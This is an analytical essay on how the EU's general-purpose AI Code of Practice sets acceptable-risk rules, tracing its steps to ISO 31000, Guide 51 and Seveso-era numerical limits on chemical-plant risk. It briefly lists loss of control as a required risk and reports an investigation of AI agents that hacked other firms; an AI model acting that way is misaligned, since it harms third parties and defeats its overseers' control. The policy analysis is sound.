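# How industrial risk management shaped the systemic-risk acceptance rules of the EU's general-purpose AI code

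## The Code, its authors and the question of acceptable risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other firms build them into their own products. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission describes the Code's three chapters in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. It contains the rules on acceptable risk, so "the Code" below means this chapter unless the context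 clearly refers to the whole document.

A provider that signs the chapter promises to state in advance what level of risk it will accept from a model, to assess the model against that level, and to go ahead only if the model passes. EU lawmakers had not specified the level themselves.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1) of the Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, places four duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find its weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against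 cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the two terms that set the scope of these duties. "Risk" combines the probability of a harm with its severity. "Systemic risk" is a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms and people downstream. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

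High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard changes as the technology advances. On a literal reading, a dangerous ability that every mid-range model already has would no longer give rise to a systemic risk in the Act's sense. As a cruder test, the Act also presumes that a model belongs to the class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and pressed the Commission to update it or find another way to limit the duties to frontier models.

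These provisions set no level of acceptable risk. Article 55 requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it does not specify how far the provider must mitigate them or what risk may remain afterwards, and it does not use the word "acceptable". A definition of risk built on probability and severity could have supported a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a given number of people, but lawmakers set no such limit for these models. The drafters of the Code introduced the word "acceptable" in its first commitment, under which the whole purpose of a provider's risk management is to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable".

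### The legal weight of a code

Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act only in the closing talks between the institutions. Neither the Council, which represents the member states, nor the European Parliament had proposed them. The idea apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed subjecting these models to untested norms. They suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct for the time being, possibly followed by European standards.

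Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates drawing up codes. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and other experts may support the work. A code should cover at least the duties in Article 55, including the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks. These measures and procedures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Article 56 does not require a code to set a common limit on risk.

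Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They can rely on a code until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published. Once it is, they can follow the standard and gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities assume compliance so far as the standard covers the duty. Providers that do neither can try to convince the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means" of complying. A code carries less weight than a standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a breach of Article 55 even if a provider followed every measure.

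The original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, allowed the Commission to give a code more force by approving it through a formal implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that power. According to its recitals, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which has a parallel rule for all general-purpose models, still refers to an "approved" code, though the recitals make clear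 that a finding of adequacy is enough.

The Commission could lay down common rules itself if the Code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or proved inadequate. It has not needed to, because the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in the summer of 2025.

### Drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups instead of writing the Code itself. The first group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered matters that ended up in the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in medical AI in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical mitigation, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance,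 with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. These nine people signed the chapter. The number for the whole Code was 13, according to the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The drafters worked fast, publishing a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for codes, but the final text appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties it was meant to explain began to apply. Between the third draft and the final text, the number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 to 10. Readers can infer little from that drop alone about how strict the final text is, because a drafter can merge two commitments without removing any of their content.

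Each draft went out for comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) put the number of participants at around 1,000, including representatives of member states and observers from Europe and abroad. Written feedback on the third draft was due by 30 March 2025, but the announcement did not report how many submissions any round received. Providers had their own workshops, and the chairs planned separate ones for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

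In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", though they also called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also backed a call to enlarge the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development. Staffing matters a good deal for acceptable risk because, if providers write their own criteria, the check on them depends on the officials who read the result.

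### Who signed, and who can enforce

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a first list of 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's own page has since listed 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the 21 are small firms with no model near the frontier, so fewer companies have to run the acceptance test than signed the Code.

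Meta refused to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also noted that the US administration had protested, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show an adequate alternative way of complying. For signatories, the Commission promised to concentrate its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them.

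The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. The AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, and until then it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the provider. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a bulletin of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems to December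 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The AI Office still prefers to start with dialogue, though it has begun to use its new powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for Brussels to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. A month later Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about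 whether the Act reaches that far, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### The acceptance test

The Code requires every signatory to assess four "specified systemic risks", whatever else it finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it easier to cause mass harm with such materials;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
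- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also use a structured process to search for systemic risks beyond these four, drawing on its knowledge of the model, past incidents and information from the AI Office.

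The provider identifies the risks and analyses each one, partly by testing the model and partly by estimating the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the results with the acceptance criteria it set beforehand in a document called the Safety and Security Framework. If the risks meet these criteria, the provider may proceed. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the start. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market, and it reports the result to the AI Office in a Model Report.

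The steps of this test resemble those in ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Major-hazard regulation, which covers chemical plants and other sites where one accident could kill many people, has long set limits that dangerous activities must stay below. AI companies had also written their own safety policies before the Code existed. These similarities do not prove where the test came from, since engineers and regulators in many fields have arrived at similar procedures. A statement by the drafters that they borrowed a rule is much stronger evidence. Without such a statement or shared wording, a link to industrial practice remains an inference, however plausible.

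Under the Code's fourth commitment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* gives in full, signatories specify the acceptance criteria and determine whether their own models meet them. The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report and can challenge both, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a common figure for judging them. Two providers could therefore find the same risk and reach opposite decisions about it, each following its own criteria. There was disagreement during drafting over whether regulators should replace these private limits with a shared, measurable one, and the final text does not settle it.

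## The assessment sequence taken from risk-management standards

The Code's test follows the order of steps in ISO 31000. The drafters said they wanted to align with risk-management standards, and their second draft repeats several phrases from ISO 31000 almost word for word. They had less choice over the meaning of "risk", because the AI Act already defined it the same way as product-safety law. That definition differs from the one in ISO 31000, which matters because a company can follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still protect mainly its own interests.

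### How ISO 31000 works

The current edition of ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is a short set of guidelines for organisations of any size in any sector. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. According to BSI, its British member, ISO 31000 provides guidance and no requirements, though people sometimes mistake it for a management-system standard.

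The process has six main steps. A hospital that is replacing its patient-records system might go through them like this:

1. Scope, context and criteria: the hospital decides what it is assessing, looks at the conditions in which the new system will run, and settles how it will judge the risks. It might rule out any outage of more than ten minutes in intensive care.
2. Risk identification: staff list what could go wrong, such as a power cut or an error in copying the old records.
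3. Risk analysis: they work out how likely each event is and how serious its consequences would be, allowing for existing controls such as paper backups.
4. Risk evaluation: they compare the results with the criteria from the first step and decide which risks need further action.
5. Risk treatment: they choose measures and carry them out, for instance by installing a second power supply.
6. Monitoring and review: once the system is running, they check whether the measures work and whether the risks have changed.

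Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout. The process need not be linear, and ISO put more emphasis in the 2018 edition on revising earlier work in response to new knowledge or experience.

The organisation chooses its own "risk criteria" in the first step and judges risks against them in the fourth. Under ISO 31000, its leaders establish "the amount and type of risk that may or may not be taken", which guides the criteria. Those who oversee the organisation should make sure that the risks suit its objectives. Two hospitals with different budgets and priorities could set different limits on outages while both following the standard.

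This freedom fits ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected profit counts as well as an unexpected loss. ISO says the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value". That purpose suits a company deciding whether to enter a new market better than one whose product might help someone attack a city, because most of the loss from an attack would fall on other people.

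### Guide 51 and IEC 31010

ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced ISO/IEC Guide 51 for people who write safety standards. Like the AI Act, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so an unexpected profit does not count as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the guide's purpose as preventing or reducing harm to people, society and infrastructure. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, whereas an organisation using ISO 31000 starts from its own objectives when deciding how much risk to accept.

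IEC 31010 is a catalogue of techniques for assessing risk and the only entry in the bibliography of ISO 31000. ISO 31000 advises companies to analyse their risks, and IEC 31010 describes ways to do so. One of them is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The catalogue helps users choose a technique for each stage of the process, but it does not define what result is good enough.

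ISO/IEC 23894 is a version of ISO 31000 for artificial intelligence. It keeps the general standard's structure and adds considerations specific to AI, according to a catalogue entry for the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2024), which is identical to the 2023 international text. Like ISO 31000, it is guidance, and it is meant for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI.

### The same steps in the Code

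The first six commitments of the Code cover all the main steps of ISO 31000, though not always one commitment to a step.

| Step in ISO 31000 | Place in the Code | What the Code adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Commitment 1, with the rules for criteria in Commitment 4 | The provider justifies its criteria in a Framework that it gives to the AI Office |
| Risk identification | Commitment 2 | Four risks are compulsory, and every identified risk needs scenarios |
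| Risk analysis | Commitment 3 | The provider tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity |
| Risk evaluation | Commitment 4 | The provider includes a safety margin and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Risk treatment | Commitments 5 and 6 | The provider adds safeguards or better security, then assesses the risks again |
| Monitoring and review | Parts of Commitments 1 and 3 | The provider runs lighter tests between full assessments, monitors the model after release and reviews the Framework at least once a year |

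The texts also group the steps similarly. ISO 31000 defines "risk assessment" as identification, analysis and evaluation, and makes treatment a separate step. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "systemic risk assessment" as identification, analysis and acceptance determination, with mitigation separate. The Code's other four commitments, on reporting, responsibilities within the company, serious incidents and documentation, are outside this sequence.

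The Code splits the first step, setting the criteria, between two commitments. Commitment 1 tells the provider to write its criteria into the Framework, but Commitment 4, which comes after identification and analysis, sets out what they must contain. The provider still has to write them early, because it must have approved its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It can change the criteria later, but it must record how and why it did so and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. There would therefore be a record if a provider loosened its criteria to let a failing model pass.

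The Code is more prescriptive about risk identification than a general standard is. The provider starts with the five types of risk in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which range from public health to society as a whole. It lists the risks of these types that its model could pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people can access it. The provider then adds the four risks that the Code specifies.

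The largest departure from ISO 31000 comes after evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk treatment" in the ISO sense includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. A company can transfer a financial risk by buying insurance, for example. Under the Code, a provider whose model fails at the evaluation step must add mitigations and return to the identification step. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Insurance might cover the provider's losses after a cyberattack, but it would not make the attack less likely or less harmful to its victims, so it would not help the model pass.

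### What the drafters borrowed and what they renamed

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, still used ISO's names for the steps, with one commitment each for "risk identification", "risk analysis" and "risk evaluation". To evaluate a risk, a provider would compare the results of its analysis with risk tiers it had defined beforehand and decide, at a minimum, whether the level of risk was acceptable.

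In an explanatory note attached to these three commitments, the drafters wrote that their primary goal was for the measures to "align closely with existing standards in risk management". This is the best direct evidence of where the sequence came from, though the note does not identify the standards. The drafters also wrote that they did not want to prescribe "an overly fixed process" that would be unsuitable for general-purpose models.

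The second draft's wording suggests that it drew on ISO 31000 in particular, since the two texts are unlikely to share so many phrases by coincidence. The draft would have providers assess risk "systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively", with the "best available information" and "further enquiry as necessary". ISO 31000 uses the same three adverbs and the same two phrases in its clause on risk assessment. Both texts allow analysis with "varying degrees of detail and complexity", and both allow qualitative techniques, quantitative ones or a mixture, "depending on the circumstances and intended use".

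Some of ISO's language survived into the final text. ISO defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". The Code's glossary also uses "alone or in combination" and "give rise to", with "factor" in place of "element". The two definitions of risk management are about as close. ISO's is "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", and the Code's is "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". The drafters could have taken these ISO definitions from ISO 31073, where ISO publishes its vocabulary separately.

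The second draft let providers take their methods for analysing and estimating risks from existing standards, in particular European harmonised ones, or from recognised good practice, but only if the methods fitted the "definitions, logic, and regulatory objectives" of the AI Act. The drafters did not explain this condition. Commission officials had argued seven months earlier that the main international AI standards did not fit the Act, and the AI Office was giving the drafters legal advice. The condition may well reflect the Commission's view, though this is an inference.

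In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters renamed the evaluation step "acceptance determination", and the final text kept that name. They probably did so because "evaluation" already had another meaning. AI developers use "model evaluation" for testing what a model can do, and the second draft used the word in both senses a few pages apart. The drafters made a similar change when they chose "risk modelling" over "threat modelling" because, according to the glossary, the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The new name also describes the step more narrowly. Evaluation under ISO 31000 can end in several ways, including a decision to analyse the risk further, whereas a provider under the Code has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

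The drafters did not name ISO 31000, Guide 51 or IEC 31010 in the second draft's commitments on identifying, analysing and evaluating risk, or anywhere in the final chapter. They were willing to name other outside documents. The second draft lists the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and reports by the United Nations and the OECD, which the drafters consulted when choosing the risks that providers must always assess.

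Standards have only a small place in the final text. According to a recital, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. In the Model Report, the provider explains how far its security measures match relevant international standards or other guidance, and Samwald and colleagues give a RAND report on protecting model weights as an example. The security appendix also mentions 802.1X, a technical standard for controlling access to a network. For risk analysis, the final text drops the second draft's reference to existing standards and requires the provider to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory therefore cannot show that its risk assessment meets the Code just by following ISO 31000.

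### A drafter's later account

Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment, co-wrote an April 2026 paper on how the standards fit the most advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues take their high-level structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 and their specific techniques from IEC 31010. For content, they give priority to Guide 51 because it offers more targeted guidance where the main aim is to protect human life. They prefer the term "risk mitigation" to ISO's "risk treatment" to make clear that they mean only measures that reduce harm.

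The Code also combines ISO 31000's order of steps with a definition of risk based on harm and the word "mitigation". The paper appeared nine months after the Code's final text, and most of its authors did not draft the Code, so it is good evidence of what one drafter came to think but weaker evidence of what the whole group intended in 2024.

The paper argues that risk management is useful for frontier AI but does not yet fit it well. Most AI standards date from before general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems built for one task. The safety practices that AI companies have developed often do not match established risk management, and may even undermine it. The paper goes through the process stage by stage and sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some remain unsolved because scientists disagree on the answer, others because new practice conflicts with established frameworks, and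 others because companies have not put into practice what experts agree on.

The difficulties start with the first step, in which an organisation has to define what it is assessing. The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for and can work out how it might fail. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its risks depend on the instructions people give it, the tools they connect to it and the products they build on it. Developers therefore also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that the methods for doing this are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A gap at this stage affects the later steps, because a provider is unlikely to test for a misuse it has not thought of.

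The Code partly avoids the problem by starting from kinds of harm instead of intended uses. A provider can assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon without predicting every application of the model. The provider still has to write the scenarios, but the Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate".

### Whose risks the process manages

The main objection to using ISO 31000 for this purpose is that it was designed to help organisations, while the AI Act is meant to protect people from them. Suppose that a company worth €100 billion believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a disaster costing €10 trillion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most €100 million a year, while the expected loss to society is €10 billion. The company would therefore expect to lose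 money by spending €500 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would far exceed that cost.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has made the objection in general terms. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a JRC brief from shortly after the Act came into force in August 2024, notes "fundamental differences" between international standards, which tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and the standards needed for the Act, which should focus on risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The brief also calls for standards with clear requirements, since a company cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following a document that offers only guidance.

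Officials had been more specific at a webinar in May 2024. The slides, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), identify several mismatches between the Act and two recent standards, ISO/IEC 23894, which takes its structure from ISO 31000, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for AI. The standards had different objectives and defined risk differently. They dealt more with organisations than with products, offered more guidance than requirements, and left technical gaps. The officials said the Act's definition of risk aligned with Guide 51, and they contrasted it with definitions based on the "effect of uncertainty".

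JRC researchers Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of what the proposed Act would require, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps. On risk management, however, the European standards bodies' joint AI committee decided to write its own text rather than develop one with ISO and IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

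ISO 31000 allows a company to consider interests other than its own. Its definition of a stakeholder covers anyone a decision can affect, including the public. Under the standard, organisations should also recognise their legal obligations and voluntary commitments, and a company can make public safety one of its objectives. But the standard leaves that choice to the company, and the JRC objects that the law cannot do so.

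The JRC was writing about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission's request for standards left out the duties on general-purpose models. The objection still applies to the Code because the Act defines risk the same way for both. That definition is also the Code's best answer to the objection. In the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the Act's definitions override the glossary where they conflict, and providers must estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The five types of risk that providers start from all concern the public. The company in the example would have to base its estimate on the €10 trillion disaster, and its own bankruptcy would not be a systemic risk merely because it was bad for shareholders. The Code also goes further than guidance because companies that sign it make commitments that the AI Office can check.

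The definition does not settle how much harm is too much. A provider could estimate the public's losses honestly and then declare them acceptable under criteria that it wrote itself. It would have to justify those criteria, but the Code offers few standards for judging them. The glossary defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, and it does not define "acceptable". Unlike Guide 51, the Code does not tie acceptable risk to the values of society. The Framework has to state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but a provider can answer that they do not. The Code therefore requires providers to count harm to the public but, much like ISO 31000, lets them decide how much of it to accept.

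The European standard for AI systems has the same limitation, although it was written to avoid ISO's focus on the organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (draft, May 2026) builds on product-safety principles and takes some of its definitions from medical-device standards. Its scope clause reverses that of ISO 31000 almost word for word, stating that the draft "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an annex that imposes no requirements. The same scope clause requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

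## Limits on major industrial hazards and their traces in the Code

Several European governments have decided how much risk a chemical plant may pose to its neighbours, and some have expressed it as a number. EU legislation on these plants sets no common level, so there is a precedent for the AI Act not setting one either. The Code differs in leaving the decision to the companies rather than to national authorities.

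### The Seveso directives

In 1976 a runaway reaction at a chemical plant in Seveso, in northern Italy, released a toxic cloud. The first European directive on such accidents followed in 1982. Laurent, Pey and colleagues (2021), in *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives*, trace how lawmakers widened it after later disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. The current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is usually called Seveso III. It aims to prevent major accidents involving dangerous substances and to limit the harm from any that still happen. Nuclear sites and the transport of dangerous substances have their own rules.

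A site falls under the directive if it holds, or could hold, more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance. A larger quantity puts it in the upper tier, where stricter duties apply. The EU had 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43 percent of them in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). The AI Act's computation threshold is similar in that lawmakers again chose a quantity that is easy to measure but only a rough guide to the danger.

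Every operator must have a major-accident prevention policy. A safety management system puts the policy into practice, covering staff responsibilities and training, hazard identification, safe operation, changes to the plant, emergencies, and regular checks on whether the arrangements work.

The operator of an upper-tier site also writes a safety report that describes the site and its surroundings, the possible accident scenarios, how far their effects would reach, and the equipment that would limit the damage. The report also reviews past accidents involving the same substances and processes. The operator has to give the scenarios' "probability or the conditions under which they occur", so stating a probability is optional. The operator draws up an emergency plan for the site, and the authorities draw up another for the surrounding area.

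Authorities should inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Between 2019 and 2022, they inspected 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least annually and 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least every three years. If an operator's safety measures are seriously deficient, the member state must prohibit the site from operating. Nine member states did so at a total of 67 sites in those four years.

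The Seveso III directive contains exact figures for deciding which sites it covers and which accidents a member state must report to the Commission, but none for how likely a fatal accident may be. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent accidents, and member states must consider the risk when they plan what to build near a site, but the directive does not specify how much risk may remain. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (2011), by Christou, Gyenes and Struckl of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the acceptance criteria as "defined by each MS" (member state). The paper is about the previous directive, but Seveso III kept that directive's rules on land-use planning.

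### Numerical limits in the Netherlands

National rules differed widely. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 report *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compares the rules then in force in seven countries.

The Netherlands had the most explicit numbers. A 2004 decree limited individual risk, which is the yearly probability that an accident at the site will kill a person at a particular place nearby. For homes, schools, hospitals and other "vulnerable objects", the limit was 1 in a million a year. For places such as small shops and scattered houses, the same figure was only a target, and authorities could allow a higher risk under certain conditions. Existing sites with a permit had until 2010 to meet the limit, and a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 a year was allowed in the meantime. From 2008, authorities had to base their decisions on results from one specific program, which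 left operators less room to choose a convenient method.

The neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders used similar calculations but stricter limits for some buildings. It allowed ordinary housing where the individual risk was below 1 in a million, but schools, hospitals and nursing homes only where it was below 1 in 10 million. A new hospital at a site with a risk of 5 in 10 million would have met the Dutch limit but not the Flemish one.

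Individual risk does not show how many people could die at once. The Dutch therefore also calculated societal risk, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. The historical guide value was:

F = 0.001 / N²

N is the number of deaths, and F is the guide value for the yearly frequency of accidents with at least that many deaths. For 10 deaths, F is 0.001/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths, it is 0.001/10,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. Because the formula squares the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. According to Christou and colleagues, societal risk criteria reflect society's aversion to accidents with many casualties.

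Suppose a site has a 3-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, and no other serious scenario. The guide value for 50 deaths is 0.001/2,500, or 4 in 10 million, so the site's risk is 7.5 times the guide value. The operator could make the accident less likely, or planners could limit the number of people living nearby. At the same probability, the site would meet the guide value only if the accident could kill no more than 18 people.

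The same site could still meet the limit on individual risk. If the accident is a gas leak, and the gas is equally likely to drift over any one of four neighbourhoods and kill 50 people there, each resident's yearly risk is at most a quarter of 3 in a million, or 0.75 in a million. This is below the limit of 1 in a million.

The two measures also differed in legal force. Authorities could not allow a site to exceed the individual limit for vulnerable objects. They had to take societal risk into account and answer for their decision, but they could approve a site that exceeded the guide value.

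### France and Germany

Until 2003, France based its planning restrictions on the worst accident that experts considered credible, without calculating how likely it was. It then moved to a method that combines probability and severity. For each scenario, analysts chose one of five frequency classes, from A for the most frequent to E for the rarest, and one of five classes of severity. Severity depended on how many people the accident would expose and how badly. A gas leak was "disastrous", for instance, if more than 10 people would be exposed to a concentration that kills 5 percent of those affected. The authorities then applied this grid, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency recorded it:

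| Frequency | Moderate | Serious | Major | Catastrophic | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most frequent) | Conditional | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | Approve | Conditional | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | Approve | Conditional | Conditional | Refuse | Refuse |
| D | Approve | Approve | Conditional | Conditional | Refuse |
| E (rarest) | Approve | Approve | Conditional | Conditional | Refuse |

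"Conditional" meant that the authorities could approve the plant only if the operator took all practicable safety measures. They could not approve a plant with a disastrous scenario, even one in the rarest frequency class. The grid therefore set a binding public limit, although analysts could use qualitative judgement to choose a scenario's frequency class.

Christou and colleagues explain such methods as a response to doubts about the accuracy of fully numerical analysis. They argue that it is much easier to defend a yearly accident probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million than a figure of exactly 3.64 in a million. The Code lets providers present their risk estimates in a similar matrix, but in France the state decided which combinations were acceptable.

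Germany, which had 34 percent of the EU's Seveso sites in 2022, aimed for plants to impose no risk on people outside their fences, as far as possible, and used neither a numerical limit nor a grid. Operators had to use state-of-the-art safety technology to keep the effects of an accident within the site. Planners also set fixed distances based on the substances present and avoided putting housing directly beside industry. Probability mattered only indirectly, when experts judged which accidents were typical and which technology was good enough.

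The Code's vocabulary is closest to that of this German approach, since it calls for a "state-of-the-art" Framework and state-of-the-art methods. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the phrase is already in Article 55 of the AI Act. German authorities also combined the technology requirement with distances that operators could not set themselves.

The differences between countries became a concern after a 2001 explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse killed 30 people. At a conference in Lille, experts found that countries reached different planning decisions because they used different methods, scenarios, data and criteria. They considered it too early for common acceptance criteria and instead recommended shared principles and, as far as possible, shared scenarios and accident data. The Commission set up a database for this purpose, but in 2009 it still contained few relevant scenarios.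 In 2021, Laurent and colleagues, all members of a European working party of chemical engineers, were still calling for standard criteria for quantitative risk analysis.

### The prevention policy and the Framework

The Code's ten commitments do not mention the Seveso directives. Each begins by citing the AI Act as its legal basis. The text therefore supports a link to Seveso only through resemblances, some stronger than others.

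The closest counterpart to the Framework is the prevention policy together with its management system. Both describe how a company manages a dangerous activity and who is responsible for what, and both should be proportionate to the hazard. A Seveso operator has to assess periodically whether its policy and management system are effective and suitable, and senior management updates them. Under the Code, a provider has to assess whether its Framework is adequate for its models, including those it expects to develop over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it.

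The Framework has two important elements that the directive's list for the management system lacks: the provider's own criteria for acceptable risk, and an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. A chemical company has less need for such a forecast, because a storage tank does not become more dangerous unless someone changes the tank, its contents or its surroundings. Both elements suggest that the AI companies' own safety policies, which already tied safeguards to what a model could do, are a likelier direct source than Seveso.

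### The safety report and the Model Report

The safety report and the Model Report both set out what could go wrong at a particular site or with a particular model, how serious it would be and which safeguards are in place, and both go to a public authority. The Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the provider must update it if one of them occurs.

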